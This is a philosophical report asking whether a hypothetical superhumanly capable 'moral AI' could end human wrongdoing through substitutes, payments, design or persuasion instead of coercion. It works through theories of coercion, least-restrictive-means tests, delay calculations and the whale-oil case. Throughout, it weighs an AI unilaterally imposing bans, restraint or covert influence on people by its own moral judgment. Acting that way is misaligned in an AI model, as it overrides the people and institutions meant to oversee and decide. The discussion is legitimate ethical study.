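# Non-coercive routes by which a capable moral AI could end human wrongdoing

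## The question, and what counts as coercion

A moral AI is a hypothetical artificial intelligence that knows what is morally right and acts on it. No current AI system fits this description, and philosophers have mostly discussed the idea as something designers might aim for. Suppose one existed, was far more capable than any person or government, and found people doing serious wrong. It could presumably stop them by force, but it might not have to. It might invent a cheap product that gives people what they wanted from the wrongdoing, pay them to stop, or design tools and buildings that make the wrong hard to do. It might also make goods so plentiful that nobody gains by taking them, help shift a social norm, or argue well. Whether such methods could be enough to end every serious wrong is an open question.

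The AI is assumed to have moral knowledge that the people around it lack. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2014) points out that medieval Europeans thought it respectable entertainment to watch a political prisoner die under torture, that cat-burning remained popular in sixteenth-century Paris, and that law and custom in the American South fully supported slavery only 150 years before he wrote. He thinks it very likely that people today also hold grave moral misconceptions. If he is right, some of the wrongs a moral AI would find are legal, ordinary practices that decent people defend, and people now disagree about which practices those are. Raising animals for meat is an obvious candidate, though many thoughtful people deny that it is wrong.

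### An argument for optimism

A short argument leads to the conclusion that the AI would never coerce anyone:

1. A moral AI would coerce people only if no gentler means were adequate to end the wrong.
2. Every serious wrong rests on a want that something else can meet, a payoff that someone can alter, a norm that can shift, or a belief that evidence and reasons can correct.
3. A capable AI could find such means and carry them out in time.
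4. Those means are themselves morally permissible.

So a moral AI would not coerce.

In premise 2, "payoff" means everything a person gains or loses by an action, as that person values it, including money, honour and a clear conscience.

The conclusion follows from the premises. If premises 2 and 3 are true, then for each serious wrong there is some gentle means that would end it soon enough. Premise 4 permits the AI to use that means, and premise 1 rules out coercion as long as such a means exists. Because of the word "every", premise 2 is false if there is even one practice whose participants want the harm itself and would refuse any replacement. "In time" is also demanding, because a method that ends a practice in forty years does not help the people who suffer from it next week.

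Premise 1 is an "only if" claim, so even if all the gentler means failed, it would not follow that the AI would resort to force. It might judge force worse than the wrong and leave the wrong alone. Law and ethics have their own tests of necessity for that judgement.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Coercion* gives the usual grounds for premise 1: coercion reduces a person's freedom and responsibility, and most philosophers take it to be a pro tanto wrong, meaning a wrong that needs something weightier to justify it. Few think it always unjustified, because no society could function without some of it. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas had something like a preference for words over force. He thought the law needs "force and fear" for those who are "not easily amenable to words". John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) supports the premise less than one might expect,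 because Mill forbade compelling people for their own good but allowed it to protect others, and most serious wrongs have victims. The case for gentleness therefore has to rest on the harm coercion does, not on a right to do wrong.

### Force, threats and the baseline

Coercion is getting someone to do or not do something by force, or by threatening to make them worse off than a baseline. The baseline is the situation they would otherwise be in, or the one they are entitled to be in.

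In *Coercion*, an article for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kiener separates the two halves of this definition. Physical coercion determines what a person's body does, as when someone pushes another to the floor or locks them up. Volitional coercion works through the person's own choice, usually by a threat. Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969), the source of most of the modern debate, dealt only with threats, but others have objected that imprisonment is as clear a case of coercion as any. Both kinds matter for a capable AI. J. R. Lucas, writing in 1966, held that a person is subject to force when, despite his efforts, he cannot do something he wants to do and could otherwise have done by himself. Even a well-made lock might meet that definition, so preventing wrongdoing through design alone might still count as force.

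Nozick gave a list of conditions for a threat to coerce. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's simplified version, P coerces Q if and only if all of these hold:

- P aims to keep Q from doing some action A;
- P communicates a claim to Q;
- the claim indicates that if Q does A, P will bring about a consequence that makes doing A less desirable to Q than not doing it;
- Q finds the claim credible;
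- Q does not do A;
- part of Q's reason is to make that consequence less likely.

A mugger who says "your money or your life" meets every condition. Action A is keeping the wallet, the consequence is being shot, and the victim hands over the wallet to avoid that.

An ordinary sale has much the same structure as a threat. A travel agent will provide a holiday if and only if the customer pays, and the customer pays to get the holiday. The difference depends on a baseline, b. Let x be what the recipient gets by complying and y what she gets by refusing, and suppose she prefers x. The proposal is a threat if y is worse for her than b, and an offer otherwise. Someone who refuses a mugger gets shot, whereas people who keep their wallets normally come to no harm, so y is worse than b. Someone who refuses the travel agent has no holiday, just as before. A proposal that combines a reward for complying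 with a penalty for refusing is a threat, because only y is compared with the baseline. An AI that promised to pay people who gave up a practice and punish those who did not would be threatening them, however large the payment.

We still have to say what b is. Nozick spoke of the normal or expected course of events, and "expected" can mean either what usually happens or what morality requires. These usually agree, but Nozick invented a case where they don't. An owner beats his slave every morning, and one day proposes to skip the next beating if and only if the slave does A. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, since refusing brings only the usual beating, but it is plainly a threat compared with what the slave is owed. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave prefers not to be beaten, so the moral baseline applies and the proposal is a threat.

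Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987) defines coercion in moral terms. On his account, a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be, which often depends on whether the proposer would violate her rights. The threat coerces only if she also has no reasonable choice but to give in. Two of Kiener's examples show the appeal of moralised views. One employer says "Fulfil your duties at work or I will fire you", and another says "Sleep with me or I will fire you". Both threaten the same penalty, but only the second coerces, because a worker who does her job is entitled not to lose it for refusing sex, while a worker who neglects her job has no such claim to keep it.

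The moralised view works well for ordinary disputes about contracts and consent, but it makes the question too easy for a moral AI. Suppose that seizing a slaveholder's estate would be a just response to his keeping slaves. If the AI threatens to seize it unless he frees them, he would end up no worse off than he ought to be, so on the moralised view nobody has coerced him. An AI that only threatened to do what was right could therefore never coerce anyone, and the conclusion of the optimistic argument would be true only by definition. Moralised accounts also have difficulty with the police, since they tend to tie coercion to wrongdoing. Philosophers who prefer a non-moralised account insist that "drop the gun or I will shoot" is coercive whether an officer or a robber says it.

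Wertheimer was less rigid than the summary suggests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, he held that several baselines are useful and that the choice depends on what is at issue in the claim. When the issue is whether a powerful and well-meaning agent has used coercion, it is sensible to count a threat as coercive if refusal would leave someone below *either* of two baselines: where they would be if the agent had left them alone, or where they are entitled to be. By this test, the mugger's victim, the slave, the gunman facing the officer and the slaveholder facing the AI are all coerced. The idle worker is not, because losing the job puts him roughly where he would have been without the employer, and he has no right to more. Some of this coercion may be justified, but it is still coercion, which would be unnecessary if the optimistic argument is right.

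The definition of coercion should also cover failed threats and bluffs. Nozick's list makes success part of coercion, so a mugger whose victim refuses to comply has only attempted it. That makes sense for deciding whether the victim is to blame for what she did. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* calls such accounts "coercee-focused", because they explain coercion by how the victim's situation changes. This report is concerned with the AI's conduct, and an AI has still made a threat even if the target defies it. Nor could a moral AI make its threats harmless by privately resolving never to carry them out. Anderson argues in *On the Immorality of Threatening* that the wrongness of a threat does not come merely from the wrongness of the act threatened, and that a credible bluff is likely to be more wrong, and differently wrong, than a false warning about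 harm from some other source.

Several kinds of influence sit close to coercion without being it:

- An offer leaves a person who refuses it no worse off than the baseline, though Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, and others have argued that some offers work like threats.
- A substitute is a product or process that meets the want behind a contested practice without the harm, and it leaves the old option where it was.
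- Rational persuasion changes a mind by evidence and reasons that the listener can weigh and reject.
- Manipulation works by bypassing or corrupting the listener's reasoning, though rival accounts place the exact mark differently.

What counts as coercion is partly a matter of definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy simply stipulates that mere disapproval, emotional manipulation and wheedling are not coercion. Mill used the term much more broadly. He wrote of the "moral coercion of public opinion" and thought stigma could be as effective as law for anyone who depends on other people's goodwill. Kiener describes some recent proposals that are broader still. For example, researchers in El Paso fitted mirrors inside shopping carts to make shoppers more aware of their weight, and the philosopher Caloia argues that the resulting shame could amount to coercion. Scott Anderson defines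 coercion as using a large power advantage to constrain or alter what someone can do. An AI far more capable than everyone else would always have that advantage, so on his account it would have to be careful about almost anything it did to narrow people's options.

The narrower definition is better here because it keeps the argument's promise specific enough to test. Acts that fall outside the definition can still be wrong. Manipulation, for example, can be seriously wrong even without a threat, which is why the argument needs premise 4.

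### Ending the conduct and ending the motive

A wrong can end because people stop doing it or because they stop being willing to do it. Immanuel Kant built his account of law on this difference. He held that a person may obey the law from duty or from aversion to punishment, and that coercion is for those whom duty does not move. Aquinas hoped that force could bring about both changes in turn, first making people desist and leave others in peace, then making them virtuous through habit. Mill was more sceptical, at least about social pressure. He wrote that intolerance "roots out no opinions" and only leads people to disguise them.

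Gentle means also differ in whether they change people's motives or only their conduct. Someone who switches to a substitute because it is cheaper has not changed his mind about what he was doing, and he may switch back if the price rises. Paying people to stop works only while the payments continue. Design can make a wrong impossible to commit without weakening the wish to commit it. Persuasion, when it works, changes the belief behind the conduct and so can change the motive too. A new norm may at first change only what people do in public, and change what they want much later or not at all.

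Whether the motive survives matters little to the victims, who need the conduct to stop. So "adequate" in premise 1 cannot mean that everyone has a change of heart, which few means would achieve and force rarely would. But if the motive survives, a man who enjoys having power over others may look for another outlet when he loses one. The AI would then have to keep its substitutes, payments or locks in place indefinitely.

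### Where the question comes from

The idea of an AI that is better than people at ethics predates current systems. In *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*, Bostrom (2006) argued that, to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit, a superintelligence (an intellect far beyond the human) could easily surpass people in the quality of its moral thinking. In chapter 13 of *Superintelligence*, he turned this idea into a design proposal called "moral rightness", under which the AI would use its superior abilities to work out what is morally right and then do it. This was an alternative to Eliezer Yudkowsky's earlier proposal, "coherent extrapolated volition", under which the AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more and were more the people they wished to be. If an AI built to pursue moral rightness concluded that there are no suitable moral truths, it could follow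 those extrapolated wishes instead or shut itself down. One attraction of moral rightness is that the AI would act rightly even if humanity's extrapolated wishes turned out to be odious.

Bostrom worried that a moral AI might sacrifice humanity. If hedonistic consequentialism is true, an action is right only if no other feasible action would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. The AI might then turn the accessible universe into machinery for producing pleasant experiences, and everyone would probably die, because human brains produce pleasure inefficiently. A milder version, in which the AI follows humanity's extrapolated wishes within the limits of what is morally permissible, carries the same risk if morality permits only the best action.

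That passage bears on premise 1, although it is not about stopping human wrongdoers. If hedonistic consequentialism were true and the AI knew it, coercion would count against a plan only through its effects on pleasure and suffering. When a gentle method was slower than a threat, the suffering of victims in the meantime could easily make the threat the right choice, so assuming that the AI acts rightly does not guarantee that it acts gently. Premise 1 is more secure if morality includes some constraint on how one may treat people, including wrongdoers.

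Bostrom would be inclined to set aside the Milky Way for humans and other animals and devote the rest of the universe to pleasure, which he thinks is consistent with placing great weight on morality. Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, doubts that it is. He argues that the choice affects only what happens in the Milky Way, where it could mean 10^24 thriving beings instead of 10^45 even happier ones. He admits that he shares the preference for reserving the Milky Way, but he objects to calling it moral.

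Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues tentatively that a superintelligence might be moral even if no designer aimed for that. Any complex goal has too much detail to program in advance, so the AI has to learn what its goal is by looking for coherence among its beliefs and its possible goals. To be coherent over time, it has to take account of its future selves, and there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant for software that can copy and rewrite itself. There is also no sharp line between the AI and the people who made it, or between those people and everybody else. The AI would end up reasoning over all creatures' goals to settle its own, and Petersen thinks that this plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

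Each step is open to challenge. Petersen acknowledges that the whole chain fails for a goal simple enough to need no learning, and he puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. He does not discuss what such an AI would do about people who behave badly.

The Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold come closest to that subject, in an essay on AI and human autonomy. They argue that, for safety, people should want machines that are ethically as well as cognitively superhuman, because humans do terrible things to one another and to other sentient creatures, and a powerful AI with human failings would amplify the harm. They separate the problem of getting machines started towards that goal from the "destination" problem of what life would be like if the attempt succeeded. Machines that held to high moral standards might discourage lapses people now take for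 granted, such as favouring their own tribe. Price and Vold wonder whether anyone is ready for "ethical overlords", and whether people want to live in "a well-curated moral zoo".

They suggest that the overlords might be so good at curtailing options that people would not notice the limits, but they do not claim that the overlords would use force. A zoo of that kind could be built out of substitutes, payments and clever design, without any threats. They also accept some limits, and count losing the freedom to keep slaves, or to put children to work in factories, as progress. They seem to be troubled by people losing such freedoms to a guardian instead of giving them up themselves.

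## Choosing the least restrictive means that works

Premise 1 of the optimistic argument limited coercion to cases where gentler means are inadequate. Judges, public health ethicists and philosophers of self-defence already use a similar rule, the least-restrictive-means test, under which a restriction is justified only if no less restrictive option would achieve the aim adequately. They disagree about how well a gentler option must work to count as adequate. When a practice has victims, whether the AI may use force can depend on which standard of adequacy applies.

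### In constitutional law

The legal test began as a check on the police. In the late nineteenth century, Prussian administrative courts held police measures against a person's liberty or property unlawful if a less intrusive measure would have served the law's purpose. Grimm (2007), in *Proportionality in Canadian and German Constitutional Jurisprudence*, describes how Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, where he was once a judge, extended this check to legislation in the 1950s. The court first makes sure that a law limiting a fundamental right has a legitimate purpose, which can be any purpose the constitution does not forbid. It then applies three steps:

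1. **Suitability.** The law must contribute to its purpose, even if only slightly. Few laws fail here, though one that made falconers pass a shooting test did.
2. **Necessity.** There must be no milder means that would contribute as much.
3. **Balance.** The loss to the right must not outweigh the gain to whatever the law protects.

Grimm uses an imaginary law to explain why the third step, balancing, is needed. The law lets the police shoot a person dead if nothing else will stop him destroying property. Shooting is suitable and necessary, because the law applies only when no milder means would work. Without balancing, the law would be upheld. In the same way, an AI that always chose the mildest effective means could do something terrible to prevent a minor wrong.

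Canada's version comes from *R. v. Oakes*, a 1986 Supreme Court of Canada decision. A statute presumed that anyone caught with a narcotic intended to sell it, and the Court held that this violated the right to be presumed innocent. To justify limiting a right, a government must show that its goal is important enough, that the law is rationally connected to the goal, that it impairs the right "as little as possible", and that its effects are proportionate. Mathen points out in the Ottawa Law Review that the law in *Oakes* failed because it lacked a rational connection to its goal. Grimm found that in later cases most Canadian laws that failed did so at the minimal impairment step, while most German laws that failed did so at the balancing step. The Department of Justice Canada's *Section 1* lists only one case, *R. v. K.R.J.* (2016), in which a measure failed only at the final balancing step.

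Grimm suspects that Canadian judges do much of their balancing under the heading of minimal impairment, where it is harder to see. Germany and Canada also treat weaker alternatives differently. In Germany, a milder means defeats a law only if it would serve the law's purpose equally well. In Canada, according to the Department of Justice Canada, an alternative need not be equally effective, provided it achieves the objective "in a real and substantial manner". Suppose a ban would end all of a wrongful practice and a milder substitute would end nine-tenths of it. Under the German approach, the ban is necessary and only the balancing step could rule it out, whereas a Canadian court might reject it earlier, at the minimal impairment step.

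Under strict scrutiny, the strictest American test, the government must prove in free-speech cases that a law is the least speech-restrictive means of serving a compelling interest (Congressional Research Service, 2025). In *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000), the Supreme Court considered a law that made cable operators fully scramble sexually explicit programmes or show them late at night. The Court struck it down because operators already had to block a channel for any subscriber who asked (First Amendment Encyclopedia). That alternative protected only children whose parents asked.

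Few speech laws survive such a test. In a June 2025 opinion quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), the Court said it had only once found that a law satisfied strict scrutiny under the First Amendment. But *Strict Judicial Scrutiny* finds at least three versions of strict scrutiny. One comes close to an outright prohibition and another is a weighted balance, so American law has not settled on a single meaning of "least restrictive" either.

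### In public health

Officials who want to control a disease often have to choose between helping people and compelling them. *Public Health Ethics* (Childress, Faden and colleagues, 2002) sets out five conditions for a policy that overrides a value such as liberty or privacy. The policy must be likely to work, be necessary, infringe the value as little as possible, and bring benefits that outweigh the infringement, and officials must justify it publicly to the people it affects.

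Their example of necessity is tuberculosis. Other things being equal, paying patients to finish their treatment takes priority over locking them up until they finish it, and anyone who favours detention has the burden of proof. To meet that burden, officials need a good-faith belief that coercion is necessary, with reasons they can defend. In many contexts, they need not try the gentler policy first. A moral AI could therefore satisfy the condition without letting a substitute run for ten years, so long as it had good grounds for expecting the substitute to fail.

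Some members of the group thought "necessity" was too strong a word. *Necessity and least infringement conditions in public health ethics* (2017) objects instead that the necessity and least-infringement conditions are logically equivalent, because a harsher policy isn't necessary if a gentler one would reach the same goal.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, arranged the options as a ladder in its 2007 report on public health. The lowest rung is doing nothing or monitoring the situation. The rungs above it are, in order, giving information, enabling people to choose differently, changing the default, offering incentives, imposing disincentives, restricting choice and eliminating choice. Each step up needs a stronger justification. A moral AI's methods fit the ladder fairly well. A substitute enables a different choice, a payment is an incentive, and a machine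 that physically cannot do harm eliminates a choice.

Griffiths and West objected in 2015 that some rungs add to people's freedom. Education, for instance, can leave people more able to run their own lives than inaction would. Angus Dawson argued a year later that the ladder gives too much priority to liberty in the sense of being left alone. Both objections are stronger when a practice has victims. Doing nothing about slavery looks like the least restrictive policy only to someone who ignores the slaves' freedom.

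### In self-defence

The usual rule in the ethics of defence is that a defender may inflict a harm only if no lesser harm would avert the threat. Someone who can save his life by breaking his attacker's leg may not kill her. Lazar (2012), in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, shows that this rule fails when the options have different chances of success.

Suppose the defender has a 0.5 chance of saving his life if he disarms the attacker, which would break her rib, and a 0.9 chance if he shoots her dead. If "could avert the threat" means having some chance of averting it, the rule requires him to disarm her, even if disarming had only a 0.1 chance of success. That gives his life almost no weight. If the rule instead lets him maximise his chances, as long as the harm is proportionate to the threat, he may kill her even when disarming has a 0.85 chance of success. A 0.05 increase in his chance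 of survival would then justify killing her instead of breaking her rib.

Lazar rejects every threshold of this sort and compares the options in pairs. He scores each option on the harm it inflicts and the harm it averts, both weighted by moral importance. Suppose one option inflicts 10 units of harm and averts 10, while another inflicts 15 and averts 14. The second is unnecessary because it inflicts five more units of harm to avert four more. It would pass if it averted 16.

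Comparing defensive options means weighting harms by who suffers them, as well as adding them up. Harm to an attacker counts, but for less than harm to her victim or to a bystander. Lazar also judges necessity by the evidence a reasonable person in the defender's position would have. Suppose a defender kills an attacker when he could have pressed a hidden button to raise a barrier. If he had no way of knowing about the button, he did not use unnecessary force.

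### Two versions of the test

These approaches suggest two formal versions of the rule. Let *h* be the harm expected to remain if an option is chosen, and *r* the restriction that option places on people.

- **Strict version:** among the options that bring *h* below a threshold *T*, choose the one with the smallest *r*.
- **Weighted version:** choose the option with the smallest *h* + *w* × *r*, where *w* is the moral weight of a unit of restriction.

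The strict version resembles American strict scrutiny and Canadian minimal impairment, and the weighted version resembles the balancing step. Here are four options for a practice that now does 100 units of harm, with invented numbers and *w* set at 1:

| Option | Harm left (*h*) | Restriction (*r*) | *h* + *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Free substitute | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Fines | 2 | 4 | 6 |
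| Prison | 0 | 20 | 20 |

With a threshold of 10, the strict version selects the free substitute, because it meets the threshold and restricts nobody. The weighted version selects fines, because removing seven more units of harm outweighs adding four units of restriction.

Lowering the threshold to 1 reverses the comparison. Only prison now qualifies, so the strict version selects the harshest option on the list, while the weighted version still selects fines. The strict version would therefore do little to restrain an AI that tolerated almost no serious wrongdoing. If no option met the threshold, the strict version would select nothing.

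The weighted version depends just as heavily on *w*. It selects the substitute if *w* is above 1.75, fines if *w* is between 0.125 and 1.75, and prison if *w* is below 0.125. So two people who agree about every fact in the table could still disagree about whether to coerce because they choose different values of *w*.

Lazar's test differs a little from both. It rules out prison, which inflicts sixteen more units of harm than fines do to avert two more, but it permits both fines and the substitute. Lazar allows a defender who is reluctant to harm his attacker to choose a gentler and less effective option. That permission makes sense for a person risking his own life. An AI protecting other people would be accepting the extra risk on their behalf, so it would need a better reason than reluctance.

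Either version can also mislead if it treats the options as mutually exclusive when they could be combined. A substitute might remove most of the demand for a practice, and a very small fine might then deal with the rest. The AI should include such combinations in the table as separate options.

### The cost of delay

Time belongs in *h*, because every year that a practice continues adds victims. Suppose a practice has 1 million victims a year and the AI has two options:

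- A ban that succeeds ends the practice after one year, so there are 1 million more victims.
- A substitute shrinks the practice by a fifth each year. There are 1 million victims in the first year, 800,000 in the second, 640,000 in the third and so on, which comes to 5 million in all.

If the ban is certain to succeed, choosing the substitute costs 4 million extra victims. But bans can fail. Participants may hide the practice, bribe inspectors or rally to its defence. Suppose a failed ban leaves the practice unchanged for 20 years, with 20 million victims, and let *p* be the chance of failure. The expected number of victims under the ban, in millions, is

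1 × (1 − *p*) + 20 × *p* = 1 + 19*p*.

This is more than 5 when *p* is greater than 4/19, or about 21%. Above that figure, the gentler option is also better for the victims, even if the wrongdoers' freedom is given no weight.

The break-even point depends on how fast the substitute works. If it halves the practice every year, the total is 2 million, and the ban does worse once its chance of failure passes 1/19, about 5%. If it shrinks the practice by a tenth each year, the total is 10 million and that threshold rises to 9/19, about 47%. Cultivated meat gives some evidence on how quickly a real substitute displaces an old practice.

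The 20 years matter even more. Suppose the AI notices after one year that the ban has failed and switches to the substitute, which then works as well as it would have at the start. A failed ban now leads to 1 million victims in the first year and 5 million afterwards. The expected total is 1 + 5*p* million, and the ban is the better choice unless its chance of failure exceeds 80%. An AI that could monitor a ban closely and withdraw it early would risk much less by trying one.

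Grimm reports that in a case about the risks of a new kind of nuclear power plant, Germany's Constitutional Court let the legislature act under uncertainty but required it to monitor the technology's development and amend the law if necessary. Reversing a ban may not restore the original position, however. If the ban had turned people against the AI, they might also refuse its substitute, and the true figure would lie somewhere between 21% and 80%.

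These calculations leave out the burden of the ban itself. With a 10% chance of failure, the ban leaves 2.9 million expected victims, 2.1 million fewer than the substitute. On the weighted version, the AI should still choose the substitute if the ban is morally worse than what those 2.1 million people would suffer. It is hard to believe that an ordinary ban would be worse than a grave wrong done to that many people.

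### Objections to the test

The most serious objection is that the test leaves victims to suffer longer so that the people harming them can be treated gently. The victims did not agree to wait, and the wrongdoers may have forfeited some of their claim to gentle treatment by doing the harm.

Legal systems have partly accepted this complaint. Since 1975, the German court has recognised a duty to protect people's fundamental rights against private parties as well as the state, so a law can violate the constitution by protecting too little. Canada's Supreme Court has been more cautious, holding that a legislature may restrict people who profit from a vulnerable group but need not do so. Coenen's *More Restrictive Alternatives* (2017) collects American cases in which courts faulted governments for not using a *more* restrictive means. Childress and colleagues also accept that society may use coercion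 to stop people imposing serious risks on others.

One reply is that a gentle means is not adequate if it leaves many people suffering for years, so the test does not require it. The weighted version explicitly counts the victims of delay in full. Forfeiture can then lower *w*, the weight given to restrictions on wrongdoers, though Lazar's example of the broken rib suggests that *w* should not fall to zero. How far it falls should depend partly on culpability, because a man who tortures people for pleasure has a weaker claim to patience than someone who follows a custom that everyone around him thinks innocent.

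If what victims suffer while they wait counts in full, the optimist has to accept that the AI will sometimes need to coerce people even when a gentler means would eventually have ended the practice. For example, slavery is so grave a wrong that if a ban were very likely to succeed, a substitute that took decades would not be adequate.

A more capable AI might have gentle means that work fast enough. Lazar observes that in almost every realistic case of defensive killing, a less lethal option exists but the defender doesn't know how to use it. For example, he can't reliably shoot to disable without killing. A far more capable AI often could, and it would also know about the hidden button. Necessity depends on the evidence available, so the same act of violence might be permissible for a frightened person but unnecessary for the AI.

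But capability also makes coercion milder. An AI that could stop an attack without killing anyone could perhaps stop it without causing pain, by holding an arm still for a few seconds. This is like adding an option with *h* = 0 and *r* = 1 to the table. Under the strict version, with its threshold at 10, the substitute would still rank first because it restricts nobody. Under the weighted version, the restraint would rank first, with a total of 1 against the substitute's 9. Greater capability therefore leads reliably away from force only if the non-coercive options leave almost no harm, or if even slight coercion is a serious wrong.

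Painless restraint by an agent this powerful takes little from the person it stops, but it may well reduce everyone else's independence, because they then live under something that can restrain anyone whenever it sees fit. A sensible measure of *r* would include that loss, which does not shrink as the technique gets gentler. Treating the loss as infinite would be a mistake, though, because few people would want the AI to let a murder go ahead to preserve their independence.

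So far *r* has been a single number, but restrictions may not all fit on one scale. A fine takes money, a lock removes an option, and public shaming damages a person's standing with the neighbours. Childress and colleagues do not believe that any algorithm could resolve all conflicts between values like these. Grimm notes that when a law imposes a financial burden, a less intrusive means always exists, because someone else could pay. By that reasoning, the AI should never fine wrongdoers when it could pay them to stop. Ranking the options by restrictiveness cannot settle whether it is fair for the rest of society to bear that cost.

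A partial ranking is still useful because the AI needs no common scale to reject an option that leaves more harm than another and is also worse for people's bodies, money, privacy and standing. For the remaining choices, Grimm advises comparing the particular aspect of a right that a law affects with the particular protection the law gives, instead of comparing liberty with safety in general. This will not settle every case, but *How to Compare the Length of Lines to the Weight of Stones* rightly argues that criticism of balancing matters in practice only if there is a convincing alternative. Someone has to choose between the fine and the lock, and declining to compare them leaves the practice in place.

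Hidden influence causes a different problem, because it can score well on the test and still be seriously objectionable. Suppose the AI ended a practice by secretly controlling what people read, so that nobody wanted to take part. Every option would remain formally open, so if *r* counts only closed options and penalties, this method scores zero and ranks as less restrictive than an openly imposed fine. Yet it bypasses people's reasoning, which is the usual complaint against manipulation, and the AI should count that as a restriction too.

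Childress and colleagues also require public justification, meaning that officials should explain an infringement to the people affected whenever possible, with only rare and temporary exceptions. A moral AI would therefore have to ask whether a method would still work after it had told people what it was doing and why. A free substitute would probably pass this test, since explaining it changes neither its taste nor its price, but secretly edited news would fail.

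## Replacing a wrongful practice with a cheap substitute

In the made-up figures in the table above, the free substitute removed 91 of 100 units of harm and restricted nobody. Real substitutes have a more mixed record. Some ended a practice within a generation, while others made the harmful practice cheaper and so increased it.

### How a substitute changes conduct and belief

In *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*, Hopster, Arora and colleagues (2022) examined four cases in which a technology helped to change a society's morality, from duelling pistols to the contraceptive pill. One way this can happen is through what they call the moral payoff mechanism, in which a new technology makes it easier or harder for people to do what they think is right. This can change both what people do and what they believe.

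The simpler effect of a cheap substitute is on conduct. A group already thinks a practice is wrong, or at least not ideal, but finds it too expensive or difficult to stop. Then someone invents a cheap alternative, and people start acting on the view they already held.

A good substitute can change the beliefs of people who see nothing wrong with a practice. Self-interest may keep them from considering whether it is wrong, or lead them to discount the evidence that it is. If they know of no alternative, they may regard it as natural and inevitable. Having one removes that excuse and their self-interest in the practice, so they can look at it more honestly.

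Let *g* be what a person gains by keeping the old practice instead of switching to the best alternative, and let *m* be how much acting against her conscience bothers her, measured on the same scale. She keeps the practice as long as *g* is greater than *m*. If *g* is 10 and *m* is 3, she carries on with a bad conscience. A substitute that cuts *g* to 2 makes her stop. Her neighbour has no qualms, so his *m* is 0 and he carries on even when *g* is 2. But he now has much less to lose by stopping, and if he reconsiders and his *m* rises to 3, he will stop too. If the substitute is better outright, *g* is negative and he switches without changing his mind about the practice.

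A substitute's effect on conduct is easier to demonstrate than its effect on moral beliefs, because changes in conduct show up in sales figures. When people condemn a practice after giving it up, it is hard to know whether the substitute or something else changed their minds. Hopster and colleagues offer their cases as philosophical illustrations and make no original historical claims. They also expect a substitute to work faster when campaigners publicise it and press the moral argument once acting on it has become cheap.

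The philosopher Nigel Pleasants applies a similar idea to slavery. For most of history people accepted slavery as part of the social world, but it was dismantled within about a hundred years of the first radical criticism. Pleasants doubts that people suddenly discovered it was wrong. He thinks they had remained complicit because they could not imagine doing without it. In a passage that Hopster and colleagues quote, he argues that reformers of a practice are greatly helped by "a plausible alternative to it that is already available" and that would not leave people much worse off. For slavery, that alternative was wage labour, which allowed critics to turn their objections into a practical proposal.

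Wage labour was centuries old by the 1780s, however, so its existence cannot explain why criticism took hold when it did. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, interviewed in Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, gives more credit to new ways of thinking, which deepened an existing unease about slavery, and to campaigners who made the slave trade visible to people who preferred not to think about it. The two accounts are compatible, since Brown explains why *m* rose and Pleasants explains why *g* was low enough for that to matter.

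But *g* was low only for some people. A British shopkeeper could support abolition at little cost to himself, but a slaveholder stood to lose most of his wealth, and for him wage labour was a poor substitute. Parliament paid British slaveholders to give up their claims to enslaved people, and slaveholders in the American South fought a war to preserve slavery.

### Kerosene and whale oil

The usual example of a successful substitute is kerosene, which replaced whale oil in lamps. Refiners made it first from coal and then from petroleum. Few people in the 1850s thought whaling was wrong, and people still disagree about it, but the case shows the effects of a substitute over a long period.

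In 1853, its most profitable year, the American whaling fleet killed more than 8,000 whales and brought home 103,000 barrels of sperm oil and 260,000 barrels of other whale oil, according to Live Science's *Why was whaling so big in the 19th century?*. Sperm oil burned brightly and lubricated fast machinery. Other whale oil was cheaper and smelled bad. Edwin Drake's well in Pennsylvania began producing petroleum in 1859, and within a few decades American whaling was a minor trade.

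Whale oil was losing its market before Drake struck oil, though. *Product Markets* (Davis, Gallman and Gleiter, 1997) lists several earlier competitors, including camphene, a bright and explosive lamp fuel distilled from turpentine, and an improved lard oil. The most serious was coal gas. In 1846 the United States cut its duty on the best British gas coal from $1.75 to $0.40 a ton, and city gas became much cheaper. American gas output was worth about a quarter as much as refined whale and fish oils in 1850 and twice as much in 1860. Whalers still made higher average profits in the 1850s than in the 1840s, because demand for light and lubrication was growing so fast.

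Petroleum then undercut them completely. These are average January wholesale prices in Philadelphia, in dollars per gallon, from Davis and colleagues:

| Decade | Sperm oil | Whale oil | Refined petroleum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1850s | 1.63 | 0.80 | – |
| 1860s | 2.65 | 1.06 | 0.55 |
| 1870s | 1.63 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 1880s | 1.02 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| 1890s | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.07 |

The whaling industry did little to stop this, partly because its members could join the industries replacing it. When New Bedford, the leading whaling port, got a gasworks in 1853, the company's first two presidents came from prominent whaling families. *Underground Whales* (UNC Press Blog, 2023) describes whaling oilmen also moving into the Pennsylvania petroleum fields. A Civil War tax on alcohol helped kerosene too. According to the University of Michigan's Ford School, the tax covered fuels that contained alcohol,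 including camphene.

Nineteenth-century whaling threatened sperm whales less than the popular story that petroleum saved the whales implies. Davis, Gallman and Gleiter (1997), in *Natural Resources*, estimate that whalers of all nations killed about 236,000 sperm whales between 1805 and 1900, or between 8% and 18% of the original stock. Baleen whales, which filter their food through plates in the mouth, may have been at greater risk. McCollough and Check (2010), in *The Baleen Whales' Saving Grace*, modelled a later arrival of petroleum and found that growing demand could have pushed the hunting of baleen whales to unsustainable levels.

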